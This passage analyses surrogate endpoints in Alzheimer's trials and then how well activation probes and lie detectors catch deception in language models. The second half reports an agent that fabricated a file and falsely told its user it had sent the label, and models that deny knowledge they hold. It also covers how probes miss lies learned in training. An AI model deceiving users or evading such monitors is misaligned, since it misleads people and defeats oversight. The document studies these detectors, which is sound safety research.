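Compared with placebo, lecanemab reduced the worsening by 0.45 points (95% interval 0.23 to 0.67), or 27%, and donanemab reduced it by 0.67 points (0.40 to 0.95), or 36%. Among all participants in the donanemab trial, including those with high tau, the reduction was about 0.7 points.

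Donanemab removed about 50% more plaque than lecanemab and prevented about 50% more decline. For both drugs, each 10 centiloids of amyloid removed went with about 0.08 points less decline on the CDR-SB. The data are too imprecise to confirm such a close match, since the uncertainty in the CDR-SB results allows anything from about 0.04 to 0.11 points for either drug. The two trials also enrolled different patients, and nobody randomised people between lecanemab and donanemab.

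Gantenerumab falls between the failures and the successes. Chen and colleagues describe its effect on amyloid as intermediate. Its two phase 3 trials, GRADUATE I and II, showed a significant effect on the CDR-SB only when their results were pooled.

Aducanumab cleared plaque in two phase 3 trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, but the high dose significantly slowed decline only in EMERGE. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo, while the low dose seemed to help. Later analyses attributed the high-dose result to a few patients who declined extremely fast and happened to be in that group, and to patients receiving less of the full dose than planned. Both explanations are plausible, but researchers looked for them only after seeing an unwelcome result. If amyloid were a very reliable surrogate, large trial arms would rarely clear plaque without helping patients.

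### The donanemab decile analysis

A much-reported analysis from October 2025 seems to show a very tight link between amyloid and decline. Practical Neurology's *Lower Amyloid Levels after Donanemab Treatment Correlated with Slower Clinical Decline* (2025) describes how researchers ranked 1,582 participants in the phase 3 trial, 766 on donanemab and 816 on placebo, by their lowest amyloid level after treatment began. They divided the ranking into ten equal groups and compared each group's average amyloid with its average decline. The R² was 0.87 for the CDR-SB (95% interval 0.70 to 0.97) and 0.73 for the trial's main scale, the iADRS, which combines cognition and daily function.

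These are correlations between ten averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Each decile contains about 158 people. Suppose amyloid accounts for only 4% of the variation in decline between individuals, and the other 96% is random. Averaging 158 people shrinks the random part to 96/158, or about 0.6%, while grouping people by their amyloid preserves nearly all of the 4%. The R² between the averages would then be about

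4 / (4 + 0.6) = 0.87

The true figure for individuals could be higher than 4%. But an R² of 0.87 between deciles is possible even if knowing a patient's amyloid level would do little to help a doctor predict how fast that patient will decline. Chen and colleagues describe the correlations between individual patients' amyloid and clinical changes in antibody trials as mostly modest.

The deciles also largely separate people on the drug from people on placebo. Amyloid fell steeply on donanemab and hardly changed on placebo, so the lowest deciles must consist almost entirely of treated patients. Any other effect of the drug will therefore look like an effect of low amyloid.

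For example, a hypothetical drug clears plaques but slows decline by 0.7 points through an entirely separate route. Five deciles consist of treated patients, with average amyloid levels of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 centiloids, and each declines by 1.7 points. The other five consist of placebo patients, with average levels of 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, and each declines by 2.4 points. The R² between amyloid and decline is 0.83, even though removing plaque had no effect on decline.

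Comparing treated patients with each other would avoid this problem, but randomisation doesn't determine which of them clear their plaques. In *Longitudinal clinical outcomes after amyloid clearance in aducanumab phase 3 studies*, treated patients who had cleared amyloid had worsened by 0.96 points on the CDR-SB by week 78, against 1.36 for those who had not, and by 1.89 against 2.63 by week 134. Judging from the standard errors, neither difference is quite significant at the 5% level. Patients who clear amyloid may also have had a better outlook to begin with. In the gantenerumab trials, they were older, lighter and at an earlier stage of the disease than those who did not.

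The two kinds of comparison gave different results in a trial in inherited Alzheimer's disease. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Examining amyloid reduction as a surrogate endpoint through latent class analysis*, studied 139 people who had taken gantenerumab, solanezumab or placebo. The trial had found no overall effect on cognition. The researchers then used a statistical model to group participants by how their amyloid had changed. Amyloid fell in one group of 24 people, 23 of whom had received a drug. That group's CDR-SB scores worsened 47% more slowly than those of the 68 people whose amyloid was growing.

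The two groups had similar amyloid and clinical scores at the start, so an obvious difference in disease stage is less likely. But 40 of the 68 people with growing amyloid had also received one of the drugs. Perhaps something about these patients' disease both weakened their response and made them decline faster. Wang and colleagues call their findings descriptive, which seems right for a comparison this small.

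The donanemab researchers were also cautious, and HMP Global Learning Network quotes them as suggesting only that the drug may have slowed decline by removing plaques. Their blood tests give mixed support. Deciles with less amyloid also had lower p-tau217 (R² = 0.86), but there was no relationship with neurofilament light chain (R² = 0.03), a marker of damage to nerve fibres. The second result shows that averaging alone does not produce a high R², but it gives no sign that the patients with the least plaque had less nerve damage.

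### Estimates across many trials

Pooling trials lets researchers compare randomised effects on amyloid with randomised effects on decline, which is the comparison needed to test a surrogate. Most of these analyses measure amyloid by the PET signal ratio instead of centiloids. In the early analyses, the most effective drugs lowered this ratio by 0.2 to 0.3.

In *Effect of reductions in amyloid levels on cognitive change in randomized trials*, Ackley, Zimmerman and colleagues (2021) pooled 14 trials, using random assignment to a drug as an instrumental variable. They estimated that lowering the amyloid ratio by 0.1 improved MMSE scores by 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.1. At that rate, a reduction of 0.3 would improve scores by about a tenth of a point on the 30-point test. They concluded that lowering amyloid doesn't substantially improve cognition.

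The method would mislead if the drugs also affected cognition by other routes. Ackley and colleagues recognised this, but thought a separate harm was unlikely to cancel out the benefit of removing amyloid almost exactly. They also could not get data from 20 other eligible trials. They argued that companies would have published good results, so leaving these trials out had probably made amyloid look better.

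A later update, funded by Biogen and written mostly by its employees, used the same method and reached the opposite conclusion. The team corrected errors in the data, including standard deviations entered as standard errors and solanezumab results swapped with placebo results. They also added one trial each of aducanumab and donanemab. The estimated benefit rose to 0.13 MMSE points for each 0.1 reduction, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.24. With the corrections alone, the estimate was 0.10, and the interval still included zero.

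Both changes mattered, but the new trials made the result statistically significant. Ackley and colleagues had already calculated that adding one large, successful trial to their data would produce a statistically significant benefit.

The update also repeated the analysis without verubecestat, which blocks an enzyme that helps make amyloid-beta, and got similar estimates. Verubecestat is still a warning against judging drugs by amyloid alone. It lowered amyloid slightly, but there was evidence that it made patients' cognition worse, perhaps because the enzyme has other functions.

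Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, used a different method and included only antibody trials. From 23 trials of seven antibodies, they took 39 comparisons between a dose and placebo. They used a Bayesian model, which combines data with prior assumptions to give a range of probable values, to fit a line relating each drug's effect on amyloid to its effect on the CDR-SB. The slope was 1.41 (95% interval 0.60 to 2.21), and the line passed close to zero, so a drug with no effect on amyloid would have little or no expected benefit.

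The three estimates look less contradictory on the same scale. The table gives each analysis's estimate of how many CDR-SB points of decline a drug would prevent by lowering the signal ratio by 0.3.

| Analysis | Drugs | Points saved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley and colleagues (2021) | Antibodies and others | 0.17 | −0.09 to 0.45 |
| Biogen-funded update | Antibodies and others | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.45 |
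| Ren and colleagues | Antibodies only | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |

The intervals overlap considerably, and all three include lecanemab's 0.45-point benefit. The 2021 estimate, which came before the lecanemab result, was also compatible with no benefit. All three analyses therefore suggest that removing a lot of amyloid has a small to moderate effect over the length of a trial.

The relationship is much less certain for any single drug. Using only the lecanemab trials, Ren and colleagues estimated a slope of 2.09, with an interval from −1.48 to 5.54. For aducanumab, the slope was 5.57 (−0.82 to 11.82). When they also used data from the other antibodies, the lower ends of both intervals rose just above zero. Even then, the intervals for the remaining five antibodies, including donanemab, included zero. Some of those five had very few trials, but bapineuzumab had about as much data as lecanemab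 and aducanumab. Using data from other antibodies also assumes that they are similar enough to inform one another, which is part of what a company with a new antibody would need to establish.

The choice of clinical scale matters too. Ren and colleagues found a weaker relationship with ADAS-Cog, a longer cognitive test, and no clear relationship with the MMSE. They had fewer trials for both scales, and the MMSE is not very sensitive to small changes, so the weaker results may be a measurement problem. Even so, these results don't support a claim that amyloid predicts benefit on every clinical scale.

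When judging a surrogate, the spread around the line matters as much as its slope. Ren and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. Even if the slope were exactly 1.41, a drug that lowered the signal ratio by 0.3 could save anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.70 points. The lower figure is less than a third of lecanemab's effect, and the upper one is slightly more than donanemab's. Uncertainty about the slope widens this range further. Ren and colleagues found that 95% of their prediction intervals contained the observed results, but wide intervals can do that without helping much in choosing between drugs.

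An Australian team got a less favourable result in 2025. They split 15 trials of seven antibodies into 27 sets of results by dose or by patients' level of risk, and calculated a trial-level R² of 0.49. They found no surrogate threshold effect, meaning that no reduction in amyloid was large enough to predict a benefit with 95% confidence. The confidence limit came close to zero at a reduction of about 0.5 in the signal ratio, well beyond the 0.2 to 0.3 that the best drugs in the 2021 analysis achieved. The team modelled the percentage by which drugs slowed decline instead of the number of points, and used fewer trials than Ren and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference.

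Differences in patient selection also complicate all of these estimates. Much of the slope comes from comparing the early antibodies, which removed little plaque and failed, with the later ones, which removed a lot and mostly helped. But the later trials required participants to have amyloid and concentrated on early disease, while some of the earlier trials included people with moderate dementia or people who may not have had amyloid. Better patient selection could have improved the later results regardless of how much plaque the drugs removed.

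Comparing doses within a trial avoids this, because researchers randomise patients between doses. In the phase 2 trial of lecanemab, the doses that removed more amyloid also tended to slow decline more, with a correlation of 0.80. There were only five doses, though, and the P value was 0.10.

### Supporters and critics

Chen and colleagues consider the evidence for amyloid consistent and substantial. They cite a correlation of 0.78 between effects on amyloid and effects on the CDR-SB across dose groups of the later antibodies, which rises to 0.84 without the high-dose group from ENGAGE. In a simulation that shuffled the pairs of results at random, a correlation above 0.7 occurred only about 0.05% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the simulation doesn't account for differences between the trials. The 0.78 figure is fairer because it includes the ENGAGE group, the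 kind of case in which a surrogate would mislead.

Biogen, which developed aducanumab and shares lecanemab with the Japanese company Eisai, funded this review. Nine of its 14 authors were current or former Biogen employees. Another author, Geert Molenberghs, helped develop the trial-level methods. The conflict of interest is a reason to check the argument carefully. The review does concede that group-level correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a surrogate. It also advises against relying on a threshold for amyloid clearance and says it remains to be seen whether amyloid will be fully validated.

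Ren and colleagues work mostly at British universities. One is at Roche, which developed gantenerumab, and another is at the agency that advises England's health service on which drugs to fund. They think amyloid could speed up drug development but warn that reducing it doesn't guarantee a clinical benefit, particularly for new drugs.

Critics of the antibodies argue that the benefit is too small for patients to notice. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* (2025) points out that donanemab's advantage on the 144-point iADRS was 2.92 points. The trial's own threshold for a meaningful change was 5 points for mild cognitive impairment and 9 for mild dementia. *The Centiloid Scale in Amyloid PET Imaging* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the CDR-SB, where the suggested thresholds are about 1 and 2 points.

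This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the thresholds describe change in one patient and the trial results are differences between averages. An average benefit of 0.45 points could mean that everyone benefited slightly, or that a minority benefited by 2 points and the rest not at all. But the critics are right that a patient whose plaque is cleared still knows little about how much benefit to expect. In the donanemab trial, treatment brought amyloid below 24 centiloids, close to the level of a healthy young adult, in about 80% of patients. Yet treated patients with low or medium tau still worsened by an average of 1.20 points on the CDR-SB.

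Amyloid PET also doesn't show a drug's harms, only how much plaque the drug has cleared. In the same trial, MRI scans showed brain swelling or fluid in 24% of people on donanemab and 2% of those on placebo. Most people with these changes had no symptoms, but investigators attributed three deaths in the donanemab group to treatment, compared with one in the placebo group.

### Treating people before symptoms

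If plaques do most of their harm early, by helping tangles spread, removing plaques before symptoms begin might work better. So far, the published attempts to test amyloid as a surrogate at this stage have used the A4 trial, which is poorly suited to this because its drug, solanezumab, removed so little amyloid.

*Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal* (Ackley, Flanders and colleagues, 2025) analysed 815 participants with complete follow-up. Solanezumab lowered the signal ratio by only 0.05 relative to placebo, and CDR-SB scores rose by 0.002 points a month more in the solanezumab group. The conference abstract gives the effect of a one-unit reduction in amyloid as −0.041 points a month, which would be a benefit. But dividing 0.002 by −0.05 gives −0.04 for a one-unit *increase*, so the abstract's sign appears to be reversed.

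The later journal abstract by Ackley, Flanders and Murchland, based on 812 participants, fits this reading. Each 10-centiloid reduction in amyloid was associated with a CDR-SB score 0.026 points higher (slightly worse), with an interval from −0.013 to 0.065. They also estimated that amyloid accounted for 14.6% of solanezumab's effect on cognition, but the interval ran from −122% to 208%. The total effect was too small to divide into parts, as in the cholesterol trial that Freedman and colleagues studied.

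At face value, the A4 interval rules out a benefit of more than 0.013 points per 10 centiloids, far below the 0.08 points for lecanemab and donanemab. But people without symptoms have little decline to prevent in the first few years, so the two figures are not really comparable. The researchers think A4 cannot determine whether amyloid is a valid surrogate.

A better test would use a drug that clears plaques in people who are still well. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 does this with donanemab, and AHEAD 3-45 does it with lecanemab. The surrogacy estimates above don't include results from either trial. Chen and colleagues say that using amyloid as a surrogate before symptoms appear needs further research, and they look to AHEAD 3-45 for some of it.

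### Lowering tau in CELIA

Removing plaques does not necessarily change tangles, at least not quickly. The review *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer's disease* notes that donanemab made no significant difference to tau on PET after 76 weeks (P = 0.97), even though it cleared most of the amyloid. Perhaps 76 weeks is too short, or the drug's benefit came by a route that tau PET does not detect. Either way, trials of amyloid antibodies are a poor test of what lowering tau would do, and testing that requires a drug aimed at tau.

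Diranersen is one such drug. It is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand of genetic material that attaches to the cell's instructions for making tau, so the cell makes less of it. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord. Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen presents Phase II CELIA data for tau-targeting diranersen at AAIC* (2026) reports on a phase 2 trial in which 416 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's received a placebo, 60 mg twice a year, 115 mg twice a year, or 115 mg four times a year. The placebo-controlled part lasted 18 months.

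The drug clearly reached its target. Total tau in the spinal fluid fell by an average of 50% to 65% across the doses, and tau on PET scans also fell. Tau therefore worked as a pharmacodynamic biomarker, as the FDA-NIH glossary defines the term.

Biogen's trial failed its main clinical test because higher doses did not slow decline on the CDR-SB more than lower ones by week 76. The lowest dose did best, slowing decline by 26% compared with placebo. It also slowed decline by 42% on ADAS-Cog13 (a 13-item version of ADAS-Cog) and by 50% on the MMSE. The two higher regimens also showed benefits on several measures.

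Catherine Mummery of University College London, who presented the results, said the trial "establishes a proof of concept" that lowering tau may slow the disease (Breindl, 2026, *Celia trial*). Financial analysts were more sceptical. Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*, called the trial the clearest evidence yet that drugs like diranersen might improve cognition, but said it was unclear why the higher doses had not done better.

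Chance could explain much of the pattern. If the four CELIA groups were equal in size, each had about 104 people. If CDR-SB changes also varied as much between patients as they did in the lecanemab trial, the 95% margin around the difference between any two groups would be about 0.6 points either way. A 26% slowing would be 0.4 to 0.5 points, which is within that margin, if the placebo group declined about as much as those in the lecanemab and donanemab trials. The higher doses also showed some benefit, so the gap between them and the lowest dose was probably smaller still. The trial is therefore weak evidence that higher doses work less well, but its week-76 CDR-SB result is also weak evidence that the lowest dose works. The lowest dose probably looks better than it is because it was picked as the best of three.

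The two-year results are more encouraging. In November 2026, Biogen announced that people on the lowest dose declined 38% less on the CDR-SB by week 96, a difference of 1.09 points. This implies that the comparison group worsened by about 2.9 points and the treated group by about 1.8. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) adds that the difference on ADAS-Cog13 had reached 54%.

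The comparison group at two years was made up of people initially assigned to placebo. The placebo-controlled part of the trial lasted only 18 months, so the last 20 weeks don't offer a straightforward comparison between drug and placebo. If some of the comparison group had started diranersen by then, the result would partly measure the advantage of starting earlier and could understate the drug's full effect. Patients and clinicians may also have known by then who was on the drug, which could overstate the benefit on an interview-based scale like the CDR-SB. The 1.09-point difference is harder to attribute to chance than the earlier one, but it still comes from the best-performing of three small groups.

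To judge tau as a surrogate, researchers need to know whether it fell further at the higher doses, but Alzheimer Europe gives only a single range for all three. If the higher doses lowered tau more, the patients whose tau fell more benefited less, as with the invented drugs A, B and C. The extra reduction might have been useless, or the higher doses might have done harm that offset its benefit. If all three doses lowered tau by about the same amount, the trial couldn't test whether a larger reduction helps more.

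CELIA therefore gives more support to lowering tau as a treatment strategy than to using tau as a surrogate. Tangles still indicate how impaired a patient is better than plaques do, but more evidence supports amyloid as a surrogate for clinical decline, because researchers have tested many more drugs that lower it. Biogen plans a phase 3 trial of diranersen, which should show whether the drug works. Establishing whether tau is a valid surrogate will also require trials of other drugs that lower it by different amounts.

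## How closely do activation probes track harmful behaviour?

Activation probes often separate the two classes in a test almost perfectly, but in most published tests the positive class isn't harmful behaviour that a model produced without being told to. Alzheimer's researchers relate plaques and tangles to the same few scales of memory and daily function, but probe researchers have no shared scale. A "deceptive" example may be a reply that follows an instruction to deceive, a text that contains a lie, or a false report that a model wrote without being told to deceive, so an AUROC of 0.95 means something different in each case.

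### Instructions to deceive

The usual starting point is a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of the model in Bajwa and Poesio's study, and the same kind of training pairs, so the training label is whether the model was told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probe beyond such pairs, on role-played characters who have a reason to lie, concealed insider trading, and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. Bajwa and Poesio report an AUROC of 0.964 for the probe on the role-played scenarios.

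Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false positives. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports another reproduction, with an AUROC of 0.963 and a catch rate of 86.7%. The AUROC is more secure than the catch rate because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a threshold error can't change it.

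The second reproduction set its threshold on 1,000 replies to everyday instructions. A 1% false-positive rate on such replies doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest reply from a model that had a reason to lie.

### Labels that describe the text

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes messages, then trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations as it processed those messages. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and mental health posts.

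GPT-4o also labelled the test data, based on the stakes of the text. A patient's question about chest pain would count as high-stakes however good the model's reply was, so this probe detects situations in which harm is possible, not harmful behaviour. The test excludes ambiguous cases, which makes it easier than real traffic. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. But the probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it needs about a millionth of the compute that a language-model monitor does.

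Other probes detect harmful requests. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained theirs on a large set of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, using four models with up to 30 billion parameters. Such a probe would flag as many prompts in a model that refused every harmful request as in one that complied. That is acceptable if the aim is to stop misuse by users. Google has deployed misuse probes in its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing designs failed when inputs went from short to long, a problem Google's researchers had to solve.

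### Lies and misleading reports that models chose

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring harmful conduct. They gave AI agents everyday office and shopping tasks in simulated apps, under some added pressure, and compared what each agent told the user with a log of what it had done. In one task, an agent had to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. Without being instructed to lie, the agent wrote its own "return label" file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

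The rate of misleading reports varied widely between models. It was 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Opus 5 produced none in the 472 runs that the researchers could classify.

Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. A probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it could use only what was in the transcript because it had no access to the activations of the model that wrote the false report. The labels came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under test, which read the transcripts alongside the logs. The result suggests that a probe can approximate Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments with little compute. It provides little evidence about whether a probe can detect an intention to deceive that leaves no trace in the text.

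In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) probed the same models that told the lies. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies written by four open models. In the hardest part of the benchmark, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does know. These denials are dishonest refusals, but they are hardly harmful, and many developers would prefer them to correct answers, so even a probe that detected them perfectly would not be detecting harmful behaviour.

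The table shows, for each of four probes, how well the probe ranks its test examples and how many positives it catches at a strict threshold. The AUROC for McKenzie and colleagues is Bajwa and Poesio's figure for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Source | Positive examples | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | False positives counted among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | Deceptive replies | 0.963 | 86.7% | Ordinary replies |
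| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes texts | 0.916 | 43% | Low-stakes texts |
| Zhang and colleagues | False claims by agents | 0.979 | 18.9% | Neutral turns in agent runs |
| Al Zami and colleagues | False denials of knowledge | 0.936 | 0% | Ordinary replies |

The probe with the highest AUROC caught only seven of its 37 targets (18.9%). With so few targets, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. The same probe caught 21 when the allowed false-positive rate rose to 2%, and all 37 at 5%. Small changes in how many false alarms a developer will tolerate can therefore matter more than the differences in AUROC between these probes.

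The figures in the last row are consistent because the threshold was set on ordinary replies, while the lies were answers to hazardous questions. Suppose ordinary replies score up to 10, so the threshold is 9. If honest answers to the hazardous questions score between 1 and 3 and lies score between 4 and 6, the AUROC is 1, but no lie reaches the threshold. To set a threshold that works in a given setting, a developer would need examples from that setting.

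Probes do worse on lies that a model learned in training than on lies that a prompt asked for. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers, and another language model that reads the reasoning the tested model writes before it answers. On prompted lies, all four tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models of widely varying size. The team then trained 13 models to hide something. One treats the user as female, using feminine word forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks.

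The median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that don't read the reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the written reasoning to verify that each model held its hidden belief.

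A model that makes a false statement may not be lying. Training can change what the model believes, or teach it to produce the statement automatically, without any belief about whether it is true. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some earlier failures of lie detectors may therefore have occurred because statements were wrongly labelled as lies.

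Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had similar trouble with their labels. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models, and roughly a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with fuller information. Many apparent cases of sycophancy, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user, seem to have been random changes of answer. Errors like these limit the score any detector can get. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong at random, a detector that always identified the real lies would have an AUROC of 0.75.

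Using the corrected labels, Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models to detect lies instead of training small probes on their activations. The fine-tuned models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, so the failure to generalize isn't specific to probes.

### How a high score can reflect a correlate

A probe can score well by detecting anything that accompanies the label in the data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed this with probes for truth. They trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, using a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. When they tested the probes on scientific facts, accuracy was 81% to 83%. Then they negated some of the facts, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit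 the sun". About half of the new statements were true, but the probes were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

If adding the word "not" had no effect on a probe's scores, its accuracy would fall even lower, to between 17% and 19%, because every correct answer would flip. The real probes' scores did change with negation, but not nearly enough. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the original scientific facts, raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

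Levinstein and Herrmann think more training data would help but wouldn't remove the underlying problem. Researchers can train only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and these also tend to be widely believed, easy to check and written like an encyclopedia. A probe that tracked any of those properties instead of truth would do well on this data. Deception probes have the same limitation, since researchers can train only on lies they have identified.

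The false denials in Liars' Bench are a clear case of a correlate. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies do. Simply checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of

0.5 + (125/139 − 135/2,000) / 2 = 0.916

without reading a single activation. The probe's 0.936 is barely better.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies worded exactly "I do not know the answer." On these 78 lies and 112 honest replies, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. This is still above the range containing 95% of the AUROCs for random directions, so some signal remains once the wording is fixed. But the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, and the remaining signal could partly reflect their topics.

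They also trained a probe on each of several datasets and tested it on the others. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the dataset used for training and 0.732 elsewhere. In 6 of the 30 transfers it was below 0.5, which means the probe tended to score honest replies higher than lies. This can happen when a correlate of lying reverses in a new setting, and it is worse than having no probe because the probe would flag the wrong replies.

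The label can also be too narrow. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a perfect probe for falsehood could miss these statements.

### Detecting a behaviour and steering it

If a probe has found the part of the model's internal state that produces a behaviour, adding the probe's direction to the activations (steering) should produce more of that behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three behaviours: deception, recognising high stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a professor's false claim. They built five probes for each behaviour, using difference of means or logistic regression and several ways of combining tokens. They used three of these for steering.

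Their main measure of steering is whether it changes the model's judgement of a transcript. The model reads a transcript in which the assistant behaves well and answers whether the behaviour, such as deception, is present. With D for the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over transcripts, the effect is

(D_steered − D_good) / (D_bad − D_good)

where D_good and D_bad come from unsteered transcripts without and with the behaviour. A value of 0 means steering did nothing. A value of 1 means it changed the answer as much as switching to transcripts with the real behaviour would.

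These are the results on material unlike the held-back training data:

| Behaviour | Test material | Best detector (AUROC) | Best steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 796 examples from scenarios with a reason to lie | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens (0.722) | Difference of means, averaged over tokens |
| High stakes | 2,984 examples from real conversations | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens (0.774) | Difference of means, averaged over tokens |
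| Sycophancy | 1,000 exchanges about arithmetic | Difference of means, last token only (0.879) | Logistic regression with learned token weights |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the difference of means steered best. Bajwa and Poesio say the pattern reversed for sycophancy.

The clearest result is the high-stakes one, where the directions with higher AUROCs had smaller steering effects. The researchers steered with three directions, adding two units of each. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 and a steering effect of 0.32, logistic regression with learned token weights had 0.755 and 0.68, and difference of means had 0.737 and 1.34.

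The deception result depends on the test set. Of the 796 examples, 742 are role-played scenarios, on which logistic regression did best, with an AUROC of 0.706. On the other 54, the difference of means did best, with an AUROC of 0.992, so the same direction was best at both tasks. In these 54, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the system prompt differs, as in the training pairs.

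The reversal for sycophancy is less certain. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they never used the best sycophancy detector for steering. Among the three directions they tested for both detection and steering, the one from logistic regression with learned token weights was the best at both.

The sycophancy probes may also be using a shortcut, detecting whether a reply repeats the user's claim. Every sycophantic reply does, but among the non-sycophantic training replies, only the 29% in which the user was right do. If the test set has the same share, a probe that detects only repetition would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855, close to the best probe's 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio say they did not check for this.

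Changing the model's judgement of a transcript also rarely changed what the model wrote. In a second test, the steered model wrote its own replies, and another model rated them from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. On the high-stakes conversations, the direction with the largest effect on judgement raised this rating only from 1.67 to 2.38. For deception, no direction moved it by more than 1.4 points. The only large change was for sycophancy, where adding one unit of the difference of means raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42. But at that setting the model was less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, and its replies were much less coherent. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and the researchers had not checked the rating model against human judges.

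A direction that detects a behaviour well can still steer it badly. Suppose one coordinate of the activations carries the behaviour plus a fluctuation caused by sentence length, and a second coordinate carries only the fluctuation. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the fluctuation. Steering with that direction therefore also changes the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the behaviour. The difference of means avoids this because the second coordinate has the same average in both classes.

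Al Zami and colleagues found a similar split in a small steering test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 27 scenarios in which the model has a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Their main steering direction was the difference between the model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. Adding this direction cut the disclosure rate from 0.48 to 0.20. An older version, based on fewer characters, ranked lies less well but reduced disclosure just as much. An ordinary deception probe's direction reduced disclosure by only 0.09, and the interval for that estimate includes zero. The researchers suspect that the character directions work partly by changing the model's style of speech.

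Detecting a behaviour and steering it are therefore separate findings, just as predicting risk and guiding treatment are separate uses of HDL cholesterol. A large steering effect doesn't show that a probe will be accurate. The model may also use the information even when steering has a weak effect, because other parts of the network may compensate for the change.

Bajwa and Poesio tested one small model, and they suggest that its size is why their probes did worse than those in earlier work. On the high-stakes conversations, their comparable probe scored 0.755, against about 0.96 for McKenzie and colleagues. Size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because when McKenzie and colleagues tried the same probe on models of 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, the AUROC rose only from 0.887 to 0.913 and 0.916. Differences in training data or in which tokens the probes used may matter more.

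### Chance findings

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity that matched the emotions in the pictures, because they had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models produces similar false findings. For example, a probe can predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

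A probe can beat guessing even on a random network, because the network still passes on information about its input. If positive reviews contain the word "wonderful" more often than negative ones, the two groups will produce different activations on average, whatever the weights are. A probe that beats guessing may therefore show only that the text contained the answer.

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with many random copies of it. If B is the number of random copies and k is how many of them give a probe at least as good a score, the p-value is

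p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

They tried this with 20 random copies of BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the trained network was not significantly better than the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the trained network was significantly better in the middle layers. In another model, probes for where places are also passed this test in the final layers.

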